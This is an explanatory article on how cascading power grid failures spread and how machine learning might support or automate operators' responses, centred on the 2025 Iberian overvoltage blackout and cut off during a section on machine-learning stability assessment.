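# AI for containing cascading power grid failures: decision support versus autonomous control

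## How a grid failure spreads and how much time there is to stop it

A cascading failure in a power grid is a sequence of outages in which earlier losses cause later ones. When a line or power plant drops out, the electricity it carried shifts onto its neighbours, and some of those drop out in turn. Most sequences stop after a step or two, often without any customer losing power. The few that continue do most of the damage. EE Power's *Preventing a Dangerous Domino Effect in Europe's Power Grid*, a trade-press summary of research on European outages, attributes 91% of the power lost in the data to cascading events. The best-known North American case happened on 14 August 2003. Around 2 p.m., a 345-kilovolt line near Walton Hills, Ohio, sagged too close to a tree and short-circuited. By 4 p.m., the blackout had reached more than 50 million people, according to an Iowa State University profile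 of the cascading-failure researcher Ian Dobson.

Control room operators can already respond to a spreading failure by redirecting power, changing the output of power plants and, as a last resort, disconnecting customers. Automatic devices do similar things much faster, and most follow simple rules that engineers set in advance. Researchers are also training software on recorded or simulated data, either to recommend actions to operators or to carry them out on its own. Which role makes sense depends heavily on how much time there is to decide, and that depends on how the failure is spreading.

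### Frequency, voltage and synchronism

A transmission grid consists of high-voltage lines that meet at substations. Engineers call each meeting point a bus, so a "39-bus system" is a model grid with 39 of them. The grid stores almost no energy, so power stations must produce what customers draw at every moment. The frequency of the alternating current (50 Hz in Europe, 60 Hz in North America) shows how close the match is, because it follows the speed at which the large generators spin. When demand exceeds generation, the missing energy comes from the generators' spinning rotors, which slow down and lower the frequency. The rotors speed up and raise it when generation exceeds demand.

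Frequency is nearly the same across a whole grid, but voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current through the lines, differs from bus to bus. Operators control voltage with reactive power, the part of the power flow that does no net work. Supplying reactive power raises voltage, and absorbing it lowers voltage. Lightly loaded lines and capacitor banks supply it, motors and heavily loaded lines absorb it, and generators can do either. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances, so a power station 300 km away can do little to raise a city's sagging voltage.

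The generators must also stay in step with one another, a condition known as synchronism. Their rotors turn at the same electrical speed, with a limited angle between them, and that angle governs how much power moves from one region to another:

P = (V₁·V₂ / X) · sin δ

The power flowing through a connection is P = (V₁V₂/X) sin δ, where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at the two ends, δ is the phase angle between them, and X is the connection's reactance (its opposition to alternating current). Losing one of several parallel lines raises X, so the angle has to widen to carry the same power. Power peaks at 90 degrees. Beyond that, a wider angle carries less power, the generators at the sending end speed up relative to the rest, and protection relays disconnect them or split the grid. These relays are local devices that act within a fraction of a second when measurements pass set limits.

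Planners and operators guard against these outcomes with N-1 security, the rule that the grid must survive the loss of any single component. They test it with power-flow calculations, which compute how electricity flows through the lines for given generation, demand and connections. The rule does not cover two or three losses at once, partly because there are so many combinations to check. Dobson, Maldonado and Anitescu (2024), in *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale*, reconstruct the network of the Bonneville Power Administration, which covers mainly Washington and Oregon, and count 608 lines. A network of that size has 184,528 possible pairs of line losses and more than 37 million triples.

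### Overload cascades

Suppose three identical lines supply a city with 240 MW. Each carries 80 MW and can carry up to 100 MW. If a fault takes one out, the other two must carry 120 MW each, 20% above their limit. If nothing changes, both will trip and the city will lose power. Load shedding, which means deliberately disconnecting some customers to save the rest of the system, can prevent this. Cutting 40 MW in time reduces the load on each line to 100 MW and keeps the other 200 MW supplied. This accepts a certain loss of 40 MW to avoid a possible loss of 240 MW. If the cut reliably works and only the megawatts lost matter, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of collapse without it is above one in six.

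The operators of this imaginary city broke the N-1 rule before anything failed, because three such lines can securely carry at most 200 MW. On a real grid, losing one line should not start a cascade. A large cascade usually requires a second fault before operators have adjusted to the first, a relay that misoperates, or a storm that takes out several lines together.

The time available to act depends on the size of the overload. An overloaded line heats up, expands and sags until it touches something or a relay disconnects it. Simulations often represent this process as a probability. *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulator in which a line within its limit never trips, a line at 150% of its limit or more always trips, and a line in between trips with probability 2·(ρ − 1) at each step, where ρ is the flow divided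 by the limit. For the city's two lines, each at 120%, that probability is 0.4. If they trip independently, there is a 36% chance that both hold through the first step. If only one trips, the other inherits 240 MW and is certain to follow. If both hold and no action is taken, they face the same odds at the next step.

### Frequency cascades

A frequency cascade starts with a sudden gap between generation and demand, most often because a large power plant or an import line has tripped. The spinning machines cover the gap at first, and the energy in them sets the initial rate at which frequency changes:

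df/dt = f₀·ΔP / (2·H·S)

Here df/dt is the rate of change of frequency in hertz per second, f₀ is the nominal frequency, and ΔP is generation minus demand, which is negative in a shortage. S is the combined rating of the running machines. H, the inertia constant, is the energy stored in their rotation divided by that rating, in seconds. The 2 in the formula appears because rotational energy grows with the square of speed, so a 1% drop in frequency releases about 2% of the stored energy.

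A 50 Hz system with 25 GW of machines and H = 4 s stores 100 gigawatt-seconds of energy, enough to supply 25 GW for four seconds. A deficit of 2 GW makes frequency fall at 50 × 2 / (2 × 4 × 25) = 0.5 Hz per second, so it would fall 1 Hz in two seconds if nothing else responded. In practice, motors almost immediately begin to slow down and draw less power, batteries begin to inject power, and turbines begin to open their valves. Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect through power electronics, so they add nothing to H unless their owners program them to imitate inertia. If H falls to 2 s, the same deficit makes frequency fall at 1 Hz per second.

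The danger of a cascade comes from the generators' own protection. Turbines suffer damage when they run too slowly under load, so relays disconnect them, and each disconnection worsens the power shortage. Texas came close to this during the freeze of 15 February 2021. Frequency on its 60 Hz grid fell to 59.302 Hz and, according to Cohn, stayed below 59.4 Hz for about four minutes. Generators disconnect after nine minutes below that level. Bialek puts the remaining margin at 4 minutes 37 seconds. Operators prevented a collapse by ordering load shedding, which peaked at 20 GW. It also left 4.5 million customers without power, most of them for nearly a week, in a cold spell that killed more than 50 people. Bialek estimates that full restoration would have taken months if the grid had collapsed.

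### Voltage cascades

Voltage can fall or rise uncontrollably. In a low-voltage collapse, heavily loaded lines absorb more reactive power than nearby equipment can supply, so voltage sags. Transformers then automatically restore the voltage on the customers' side, which brings demand back up and draws more current through the same lines. Once local generators reach their reactive power limits, the collapse may take only seconds.

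In the opposite case, too little equipment absorbs reactive power. Voltage rises until protection systems disconnect generators, and it rises further if some of those generators were absorbing reactive power. The blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 spread this way. Load shedding works well against low voltage but can make high voltage worse, because removing demand reduces the load on the lines, and lightly loaded lines supply reactive power. An automatic rule that helps in one kind of cascade may therefore worsen another.

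Large blackouts tend to combine these mechanisms, and problems can appear far from where they began. *Dynamic Modeling of Cascading Failure in Power Systems* (2014) describes simulated cascades on a 39-bus and a 2,383-bus system. In the smaller system, the loss of two lines set off strong oscillations and then load shedding. In the larger one, the buses with low voltage or frequency could be far from the lines that failed first, and the sequence followed no easily predictable pattern. *Dynamically induced cascading failures in power grids* (2017) notes that most models treat a cascade as a series of steady states and leave out the swings in between, which can overload a line that looks safe in the steady state.

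### What starts a cascade

Storms are the most familiar trigger. High wind and ice can bring down several lines in the same hour, which a rule designed for single losses doesn't cover. *Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017) uses 42,561 planned and automatic line outages recorded by a North American utility over 14 years. It reports that bad weather raises the outage rate and also interacts with the spread of failures afterwards. Heat and smoke from wildfires can short-circuit lines, and wildfires also lead utilities to switch off lines on purpose. Attackers can cut equipment physically or operate it through hacked control systems. In simulations reported in *Dynamical Analysis of Power System Cascading Failures Caused by Cyber Attacks* (Rajkumar, Ştefanov and colleagues, 2024), cyberattacks made cascades run at least three times as fast.

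Routine maintenance can also start a cascade. In September 2011 a worker carrying out a routine procedure at the North Gila substation in Arizona tripped a 500-kilovolt line, and more than 2 million people in the Southwest lost power. Power Magazine traces Chile's blackout of 25 February 2025 to a communication channel that failed during troubleshooting at a 500-kilovolt substation. The failure disrupted the automatic protection system, which contributed to the blackout by separating the north of the grid from the south.

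Data centres have added another trigger, the sudden loss of demand instead of supply. When a fault on the grid makes the voltage dip briefly, a data centre's own protection systems may switch the whole site to backup power. Hundreds of megawatts of demand can disappear at once, leaving the grid with a surplus of power. In the 25 GW system above, a sudden loss of 1 GW of demand would push frequency up at 0.25 Hz per second, and voltage would also rise.

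The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's large grids, has analysed numerous events of this kind in the Eastern and Texas grids since 2022. According to NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026), planning studies had not predicted them. The agenda contains a draft Level 3 alert, only the third of its kind, planned for publication on 4 May 2026. The draft lists seven "essential actions", which companies must report on but which NERC cannot enforce with penalties. In one, NERC asks grid companies to evaluate how data centres' own protection responds to faults that the grid's relays clear normally, and to work with the sites, where possible, to keep them connected during such faults. In another, it asks grid operators to set up direct communication with data centres so that the operators can issue instructions.

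Such a channel is useful for agreeing in advance how fast a site may raise or lower its consumption, but it can do little during the event itself. NERC gives an example of a protection setting that trips a site once voltage has been at 85% of normal for 30 seconds. Even this slow setting gives an operator only half a minute to notice the dip, work out which site is at risk and reach someone there, and faster settings leave no time to do so.

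### How much time there is

Utility records give a fairly good picture of the fastest stage. Dobson and colleagues grouped automatic line outages that began within the same minute, reasoning that protection relays finish acting in less time than that. In nineteen years of Bonneville data they found 11,836 such groups, of which 93% involved a single line, 5% two lines and 2% three or more. Twelve years of data from New York gave almost the same split. So relays, which act alone and follow fixed settings, nearly always stop a fault at one or two lines.

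The number of lines lost in a group follows a heavy-tailed distribution. The probability of losing k lines is proportional to 1/k^4.09, so doubling the number of lines multiplies the probability by about 0.06. Very large groups are rare but still occur every few years, whereas under a bell-shaped or exponential distribution they would be practically impossible. An earthquake caused one of the very large groups on Bonneville's grid.

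After this first minute, the pace depends on the mechanism. Henneaux (2016) explains why many blackouts begin slowly. On an N-1 secure grid, the first loss cannot cause a quick collapse, but it can leave other lines running hot, which makes further losses more likely over the following minutes. This slow cascade continues until the accumulated losses make the grid electrically unstable, and a rapid succession of events follows. Rajkumar and colleagues put the slow phase at minutes to hours and the fast phase at milliseconds to seconds.

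Researchers divide the slow phase into generations, sets of outages that occur almost together. Zhou and colleagues put the typical interval between generations at 10 to 20 minutes, a figure they take from an analysis of real outage data, *Observed acceleration of cascading outages* (Noebels, Dobson and Panteli, 2021). As that title indicates, cascades speed up as they go. In an extreme example, the 2,383-bus simulation in *Dynamic Modeling of Cascading Failure in Power Systems*, components failed slowly at first, then faster as the number of failures grew, and most of the line outages and load shedding came in a final burst.

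The 10-to-20-minute figure describes typical cascades, most of which were never going to become blackouts, so it is a poor guide to the gap before the critical step in a severe one. It also depends on how analysts group the outage records. *Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* assigns outages to the same cascade if less than an hour separates each from the next, because operators usually complete their actions within an hour. Related studies start a new generation after a gap of at least a minute. Under those definitions every interval must fall between one minute and one hour, so a typical value somewhere in the middle is partly a result of the grouping. The figure is still useful as an order of magnitude. Ten to 20 minutes is enough time for a person to read a recommendation, check it and act, if they know something is wrong.

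*Machine Learning Applications in Cascading Failure Analysis in Power Systems* (Sami and Naeini, 2023) notes that in the blackouts of 2003 and 2011, the software that estimates the state of the grid had failed and operators lacked a clear picture of events. It adds that timely load shedding, or splitting the grid into self-sufficient islands, could have greatly reduced the damage. In 2003 there was some time to act, but nobody used it. Better information may therefore be worth as much as faster action during the slow phase of a failure. Once failures come in quick succession, a recommendation arrives too late to help, and Sami and Naeini found few studies that attempt to intervene at that stage.

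### How software learns to recognise or stop a cascade

Supervised learning trains a model on examples with known answers. For cascades, researchers typically simulate thousands of outages and record the flows, voltages and line states just after the first fault in each, along with what happened next. Training adjusts the model's parameters to bring its predictions as close as possible to the recorded outcomes, and the researchers then test the model on cases that were not used in training. The prediction can be a category, such as whether customers will lose power, or a number, such as the flow on each line. Sami and Naeini describe both kinds of model, including a neural network that estimates the flow on every line after each step of a cascade and uses the result as its next input. Large cascades are rare, so most examples come from simulators, and a high accuracy score may mean little.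 On the Bonneville records, a model that always predicted a single-line outage would be right 93% of the time but would miss every outage involving more than one line.

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to maximise a numerical reward. At each step the controller receives the state of the grid and picks an action, the simulator computes the result, and training makes actions that led to higher total reward more likely. Zhou and colleagues' controller receives the status and loading of every line and may disconnect one line per generation of the cascade or do nothing. It loses about one point for each further generation and each further line outage, up to one point for the share of demand lost, a little for intervening, and 100 points if the power-flow calculation finds no solution. In 1,000 simulated cascades on a 118-bus system, the trained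 controller clearly reduced the number of generations and line outages. It reduced load shedding only slightly, which the researchers attribute to the small weight of load shedding in the reward. Customers would have given it more weight. The simulator computes a series of steady states, so the controller was not trained on the swings between them.

### Four degrees of automation

A trained model can have very different powers in a control room. The table shows how the 40 MW cut in the three-line example would work under four degrees of automation.

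| Degree | What the software and the operator do | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The software recommends the cut; the operator decides and carries it out | No cut |
| Approval | The software prepares the commands and sends them only after the operator agrees | No cut |
| Veto | The software announces the cut and makes it after a set delay unless the operator stops it | The cut goes ahead |
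| Automatic control | The software makes the cut at once; the operator can only supervise, switch it off or correct it afterwards | The cut has already happened |

Under approval, the operator doesn't have to issue the commands, which may save several minutes when the action involves many substations. Moving from approval to veto changes what happens when the operator is too busy, confused or distracted to respond. Under advice or approval, the two remaining lines stay at 120%, while under a veto the software goes ahead and some customers lose power, perhaps because of a faulty sensor reading.

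Panteli, Crossley and Kirschen, in *Reliability analysis of defense plans against slow and fast cascading phenomena*, divide the work between operators and automatic actions according to the speed of the blackout. The figures above support this at the extremes. With 10 to 20 minutes between generations, all four degrees are possible. When frequency is falling by half a hertz per second, only automatic control can act in time, and protection relays have worked that way for decades without machine learning. A veto needs a delay long enough for the operator to understand the proposed action and short enough for the action still to work. Such a delay would have been possible in Texas, where a little over four and a half minutes remained, but it is not possible when frequency falls by 1 Hz in two seconds.

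## Automatic defences without AI, and why they failed in Spain and Portugal in 2025

In most of a grid's automatic defences, a device measures one or two quantities, compares them with a fixed setting, and acts if the reading stays past the setting for long enough. None of the defences described here uses machine learning. On 28 April 2025 the load-shedding systems in Spain and Portugal worked as designed, but both countries lost power in under 90 seconds.

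### What already acts without a person

A protection relay measures current, voltage or frequency at one piece of equipment, such as a line, a transformer or a power plant, and disconnects it by opening a circuit breaker. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) describes a simulation with typical relay settings from published standards, in which an overvoltage relay disconnects a plant after 1 second at 110% of normal voltage, or after 0.16 seconds at 120%. The relay protects the plant without any information about the rest of the grid, and neighbouring plants have to make up for the loss. If they are close to their own relays' limits, they may disconnect next.

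Generators have two controllers that respond continuously. The governor measures the machine's speed and opens or closes its valves. With 5% droop, a common setting, a machine on a 50 Hz grid raises its output by 8% of its rating when frequency falls by 0.2 Hz. The machine needs spare capacity to do this, and the extra power may have to travel over lines that the original fault has already overloaded. The voltage regulator measures voltage at the generator's terminals and adjusts its reactive power within a few hundred milliseconds. When voltage is high, it makes the machine absorb reactive power until a limiter caps the absorption to keep the machine in step with the grid. Badly tuned controllers can also cause oscillations.

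Under-frequency load shedding is the last defence against a shortage of generation. Relays at substations measure frequency and disconnect blocks of customers in stages as it falls. The table uses the settings from Albustami and Taha's simulation, six stages of 7.5% each between 49.0 and 48.0 Hz, and assumes the stages are evenly spaced.

| Frequency | Share of load disconnected so far | In a grid with 25 GW of demand |
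|---|---|---|
| 49.0 Hz | 7.5% | 1.9 GW |
| 48.8 Hz | 15% | 3.8 GW |
| 48.6 Hz | 22.5% | 5.6 GW |
| 48.4 Hz | 30% | 7.5 GW |
| 48.2 Hz | 37.5% | 9.4 GW |
| 48.0 Hz | 45% | 11.3 GW |

In the previous section's 25 GW example, a 2 GW deficit made frequency fall by 0.5 Hz per second. Frequency would reach 49.0 Hz after two seconds, and the first stage would then disconnect about 1.9 GW of demand. The remaining deficit of roughly 0.1 GW would lower frequency by only 0.03 Hz per second, which the governors could easily handle.

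The blocks are fixed, however, so a stage may disconnect much more demand than the deficit and send frequency too high. The relays also disconnect whole feeders, including any rooftop solar panels on them, so disconnecting a feeder that exports solar power at noon removes supply from the grid. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), from the American research institute EPRI, describes a five-year international trend of load-shedding schemes disconnecting less demand than expected in major events. The utilities Iberdrola and Endesa, which both own power stations in Spain, paid for the review, so its criticisms of the Spanish grid operator warrant some caution.

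Under-voltage load shedding measures voltage instead, and disconnects customers in an area where it stays too low for several seconds. If the delay is too short, customers may lose power over a dip that would have recovered by itself. Some grid operators also stop transformers from automatically restoring customers' voltage, because restoring it can hasten a collapse, as it did in the French blackout of 1978.

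Remedial action schemes are pre-programmed responses to specific outages that engineers have studied. A typical scheme detects that a particular line has overloaded or opened, and immediately reduces a particular power plant's output or disconnects the plant. More elaborate schemes control plants and batteries over a wide area using phasor measurement units, which report voltage and current many times a second with precise time stamps. Each scheme depends on the study behind it, so it may do nothing in an outage that nobody studied. If it misfires, it disconnects a healthy plant.

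The last resort is to split the grid into islands. Out-of-step protection detects when two regions are losing synchronism and opens the lines between them. This protects the healthy region but may leave the other with too little generation to avoid a blackout. According to EPRI, the industry has moved away from opening such lines unless it is unavoidable, because connected grids can support each other.

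### From oscillations to high voltage

ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate the blackout in Spain and Portugal. Its *Expert Panel Final Report*, published on 20 March 2026, describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage.

Wind and solar plants generated around 70% of Spain's electricity that day, many of them in the south-west. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) counts only ten conventional power stations providing fast voltage control, few of them near that region. Such stations control voltage by supplying or absorbing reactive power, which is hard to transmit over long distances. Most wind and solar plants were technically able to help, but Spanish rules had them run at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in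 a fixed ratio to their output regardless of the voltage.

Two oscillations came first. From 12:03 to 12:08, power and voltage swung at 0.63 Hz, roughly once every 1.6 seconds, which the panel traced to converter controls in southern Spain. From 12:19 to 12:22 there was a slower swing of about 0.2 Hz, in which the Iberian grid swung against the rest of the continent. European operators know this pattern and have a protocol for it. They reconnected ten transmission lines in Spain, cut exports to France and switched the direct-current link with France to a fixed power flow. Because voltage had fallen during the swings, they also disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power and so lower voltage.

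These steps raised voltage through the lines themselves. A line's net absorption of reactive power is roughly

Q = X·I² − B·V²

where I is the current, X the reactance, V the voltage and B a measure of the line's capacitance. The first term is what the line absorbs and the second what it supplies. Suppose a line absorbs 100 Mvar (megavars, the unit of reactive power) and supplies 80, a net absorption of 20. If its current falls by 30%, it absorbs only 49 Mvar but still supplies 80. It has become a source of 31 Mvar, and voltage rises. Cutting exports reduces the current in this way. Reconnecting a parallel line does it too, by spreading the same power over more lines, and the extra line adds capacitance of its own.

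The panel considers the measures successful against the oscillations, but EPRI is less convinced. It estimated damping ratios close to zero during the swings, meaning the swings were barely dying away, and suggests that hydroelectric plants with suitable controls might have been brought online instead. Such plants would have damped the swings and absorbed reactive power. Both accounts agree that the measures raised voltage.

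### The last 90 seconds

By 12:32 the oscillations had subsided and voltage had settled below 420 kV, the usual upper limit for Europe's 400-kilovolt grid. The voltage then began to rise at many points at once. Over the next 48 seconds large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, and because they ran at a fixed power factor, they also absorbed less reactive power. Albustami and Taha estimate that reduction at about 100 Mvar, assuming a power factor of 0.98. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* also reports a 208 MW drop in output from smaller wind and solar units, and a 317 MW rise in the net demand of local networks, partly because rooftop solar systems had tripped on high voltage.

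At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 MW of generation. The plants behind it had been absorbing 165 Mvar of reactive power, more absorption than the whole preceding ramp had removed. Voltage on the transformer's 400 kV side was 417.9 kV, which is within the normal range, but the relay measured the 220 kV side, where the voltage was too high. Transformers can adjust the ratio between the two sides, but each step typically takes 30 seconds or more, so a fast rise on one side passes straight to the other.

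Nineteen seconds later, at 12:33:16, another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz, followed about a second later by 928 MW across several provinces. Each loss removed some reactive power absorption and reduced the power flowing through the lines, so voltage rose again and reached the trip settings of more relays. Some plants tripped at voltages that the rules required them to withstand, because their owners had set the protection too low or without the necessary delay. Spain's rules also left little margin, because they allowed the 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kV at times but only required plants to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age.

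At 12:33:19 frequency was falling and Spain and Portugal were losing synchronism with the rest of Europe. By 12:33:21 automatic protection had disconnected all the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco. The direct-current link to France, which was still exporting power under the fixed setting that operators had chosen to damp the oscillations, disconnected three seconds later. The separation left the rest of Europe undisturbed, apart from a small area of southern France, but it did not prevent the loss of supply in Spain and Portugal. Restoring supply took up to 12 hours in Portugal and up to 16 in parts of Spain.

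### Why load shedding could not stop it

The three large disconnections removed about 2 GW, or 8% of Spain's demand of roughly 25 GW. The earlier reduction of 500 MW brings the total to 10%. With the settings in the table above, two stages of load shedding would cover a simple shortage of that size. But load-shedding relays respond to frequency, and while Iberia was still synchronised with the continental grid, generators across Europe were holding its frequency up. ENTSO-E's timeline places the fall in frequency at 12:33:19, after all three losses, so nothing triggered the relays before then.

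When the automatic defences did react, they made the voltage problem worse. Once customers are disconnected, their motors stop absorbing reactive power and the lines that supplied them carry less current, which raises the voltage just as cutting exports does. This brought plants that were already close to tripping on high voltage even closer to doing so. The Spanish plan also disconnects the pumps of pumped-storage power stations, which has the same side effect. Bialek and EPRI both conclude that shedding load tends to aggravate an overvoltage, though neither isolates how much it contributed in the final seconds. By then the grid had lost more than 2 GW of generation and was losing synchronism, so it would probably have collapsed even without the load shedding.

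More inertia would not have prevented this either. The panel simulated the event with more spinning mass, and Iberia still lost synchronism. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, had similarly concluded in its own report the previous June that the defences activated as planned but could not isolate an incident of this kind.

A grid can survive high voltage and the loss of a few plants. Albustami and Taha added renewable plants with protection systems to a synthetic 2,000-bus grid, sized three of them to match the first plants lost in Spain, and applied operator actions similar to those taken there. They ran 57 simulations of this grid and its variants, some of which had smaller voltage margins or fewer conventional generators online. At most four plants tripped in any simulation, and the grid never shed load or separated. To reproduce the collapse, they then made the grid more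 like Spain's, with more plants at a fixed power factor, fewer conventional generators online and lower exports. The model isn't a replica of the Iberian grid, but it suggests that the same triggers could have done little damage on a grid with stronger voltage control.

### The reactors nobody had time to connect

Spain had unused equipment that could have lowered the voltage. At 12:32 about 58% of its shunt-reactor capacity was connected, according to ENTSO-E, and connecting reactors had helped to steady the voltage until then. Operators had disconnected some of the other 42% a few minutes earlier to deal with low voltages during the oscillations.

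A breaker can connect a reactor in a fraction of a second. The delay in Spain came from relying on operators to notice the voltage rise, choose a reactor and issue the command manually. EPRI counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning, mostly of reactors and lines. It notes that tools for checking grid security usually run every 5 or 10 minutes, so the grid can change several times before an operator sees the result of the last action. The panel judged manual voltage control too slow for the final 38 seconds, when only the fast controls of generators, converters and similar devices could have helped.

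Other countries had already automated the task without machine learning. According to EPRI, France's grid operator automatically switches about half of its reactors and capacitors. A seven-second fault severely tested Sweden's automatic system in 2022, causing 35 devices to switch in quick succession. Voltage briefly went too low and too high, but no customers lost power.

Automatic switching can fail on a weak grid, where connecting one reactor can lower voltage so far that the controller disconnects it again, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this hunting, and grid operators commonly turn automatic switching off while they restore a grid after a blackout. Oscillations like those in Spain could cause a similar problem. The slower one took about five seconds per swing, so a controller with a one- or two-second delay might have switched reactors on and off with it. A delay of ten or fifteen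 seconds would avoid most of this and still fit within the 57 seconds between the start of the voltage rise and the Granada trip.

The voltage threshold matters as much as the delay. A rule that connects reactors above 420 kV would not have acted at Granada before the first trip, because the voltage there was 417.9 kV. It might have acted elsewhere, or in the 19 seconds before the Badajoz losses. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. They do not show that connecting the idle 42% would have been enough, and much would have depended on where those reactors were.

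### What the panel recommends

The panel recommends that generators stop operating at a fixed power factor and control voltage directly wherever possible. A solar plant would then absorb more reactive power as voltage rises, rather than adjusting it in proportion to its own output. A different form of the recommendation applies to conventional stations. Several large generators matched their required reactive power in fewer than 75% of the samples taken that morning, and the Spanish rules did not specify a response time or penalise shortfalls. The panel did not determine whether any of these generators had broken the rules. Spain has since begun to let renewable plants take part in voltage control.

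Power Magazine reports a recommendation that grid operators automate the switching of reactors. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) puts this more cautiously, saying operators should study whether to automate it in detail and consider a common European approach where appropriate. Other recommendations would align Spain with the European voltage limit of 420 kV, correct the protection settings at power plants, and have grid operators keep enough fast reactive power in reserve and monitor it in real time.

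The panel also found the defence plans poorly equipped for a fast overvoltage cascade, since their designers had mainly prepared for falling frequency. It recommends that the plans detect rapid voltage changes and respond before the older measures activate. It also recommends that load shedding take account of solar panels, for example by leaving a feeder connected while it is exporting power. The recommendations are not binding, and the panel has no mandate to monitor whether anyone follows them. Red Eléctrica insists that it "did not fail", and says that many of the recommendations are already in place or under way in Spain.

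### North Macedonia, three weeks later

An overvoltage also blacked out North Macedonia on 18 May 2025, but much more slowly, over about two and a half hours. ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in North Macedonia on 18 May 2025* (2026) reports that at 02:26 overvoltage relays disconnected two of the transformers linking the country's 400-kilovolt grid to the 110-kilovolt network that supplies all its customers. Demand was low, and the lines were so lightly loaded that they were supplying reactive power. Operators had both transformers back by 02:52, but one tripped again at 02:59 and the other at 03:34, and attempts to reconnect them failed. At 04:59 the last connection between the two networks was lost, and the 110-kilovolt network collapsed with about 485 MW of demand. The 400-kilovolt grid stayed live throughout.

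As in Spain, relays that protected individual transformers disconnected the country's customers one step at a time. But here the operators had two and a half hours to act, and they had been warned. The regional centres that check the grid a day ahead had found it N-1 secure for power flows but predicted that every 400-kilovolt node in the country would exceed its voltage limit. The national operator, MEPSO, had known about high night-time voltages for years and had already adjusted transformer protection and switched off one internal line to reduce them.

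After the blackout, MEPSO disconnected two 400-kilovolt lines to neighbouring countries that had been carrying reactive power into its grid. This lowered the voltage enough to reconnect the transformers, and supply was back by 07:47. It is hard to say whether the same step would have been safe at three in the morning, because opening those lines also weakens the grid while customers still depend on it. A tool could have assessed this in the time available. In Spain, by contrast, no tool that relied on a person could have helped after the Granada trip.

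### What AI could have added

ENTSO-E describes the panel's remedies as "already technologically deployable". Automatic reactors, voltage control at solar plants and correct relay settings all rely on established engineering. pv magazine reports that operators also could not see in real time how far the reactive power from generators fell short of what the grid needed. This gap would be even simpler to fix, because the shortfall can be calculated by subtracting the measured reactive power from the amount required.

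The case for learned software is stronger in the hours before 12:32, when operators needed to know whether a switching action that damped an oscillation would bring a power plant close to its overvoltage setting. Albustami and Taha propose a tool for this that advises operators but takes no action itself. It uses a physical model of the grid instead of machine learning. For each plant, it computes the margin between the voltage at the relay and the voltage at which the relay trips. It then calculates how much a given event would raise the voltage at the relay, and divides that rise by the margin. If one plant's trip uses up 0.6 of a neighbour's margin and another's uses 0.5, the total is 1.1, so the tool predicts that the neighbour trips as well. It adds the neighbour to the list of tripped plants and repeats the calculation until the list stops growing. Finally, it searches for the cheapest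 set of fast actions that would keep the voltage at every relay below its trip setting.

The researchers compared the tool with full simulations on four standard test grids and on the 2,000-bus grid. It flagged every event that caused a further trip within the time window, and never certified a plant that then tripped. It is conservative, so some of its alarms may be false. No control room has used it. A trained model could in principle give similar answers faster, which would help when operators make a hundred switching actions in a morning.

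Either kind of tool would have struggled with the data from 28 April. Many plants had protection settings that differed from the requirements, and nobody was monitoring most rooftop solar systems. A model trained on simulations with the official settings would have learned that those plants stay connected at voltages where they tripped. Records of past events could not have filled the gap, because continental Europe had never had an overvoltage cascade. But high voltage was common in Spain, and EPRI describes the grid repeatedly exceeding voltage limits. Software trained to spot unusual conditions might have treated high voltage as normal, as EPRI suggests operators can.

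Operators already knew about at least part of the problem. EPRI reviewed recordings, supplied by Endesa, of calls between the control rooms of Red Eléctrica and the local network in the south-west. In them, Red Eléctrica's operators said that the south was short of power stations that could control voltage. They mentioned the market's order of dispatch, which calls on the cheapest plants first, as an obstacle to starting more. It is unclear from the recordings whether they thought they were allowed to override it. Because they had already discussed starting more plants, a recommendation to do so would have helped only if it came with clear authority to act on it, or with an estimate of the risk convincing enough to justify the cost.

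The most promising arrangement for the last minute combines a slow calculation with a fast rule. Albustami and Taha suggest that their tool could prepare remedial action schemes after each update of the grid's state, choosing which reactors or converters should respond to each trip. An operator could review these settings several minutes ahead, and a simple device would carry them out within the relay's delay. At Granada, the device could have reacted when the transformer's breaker opened, without waiting for the voltage to reach 420 kV.

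## Detecting instability with machine learning

Control rooms already run slow calculations of this kind around the clock. Every few seconds, sensors report flows, voltages and breaker positions. A program called the state estimator fits these readings to a model of the grid to detect bad readings and estimate values where there are no sensors. Contingency analysis then uses this model to check N-1 security, running one power-flow calculation for each possible loss. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) lists both programs among the critical tools of North American control rooms, along with tools that simulate the grid's dynamic behaviour.

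A power-flow calculation shows where the grid would settle after it loses a component. Only a dynamic simulation shows whether it would reach that state, because generators can lose synchronism first. Engineers call the combined process online security assessment, and the dynamic simulation is its bottleneck. Researchers train models to predict the simulation's result in a few milliseconds. Nearly all the evidence for these models comes from simulated faults, even when the operating data come from a real grid.

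### Why the simulations take so long

A dynamic simulation applies a fault, such as a short circuit that relays clear by opening a line, and then recalculates the speed and angle of every generator in short time steps. *Steady-state data-driven dynamic stability assessment in the Korean power system* (Song, Min and Jung, 2025) uses a model of the Korean grid, which has more than 400 generators, and time steps of 0.0083 seconds. Simulating ten seconds of grid time takes about 1,200 steps, and screening one fault takes 3.9 seconds. Korea's control system must finish its static and dynamic checks for eight forecast cases within 15 minutes. That leaves less than two minutes per case, enough to screen about 29 faults one after another.

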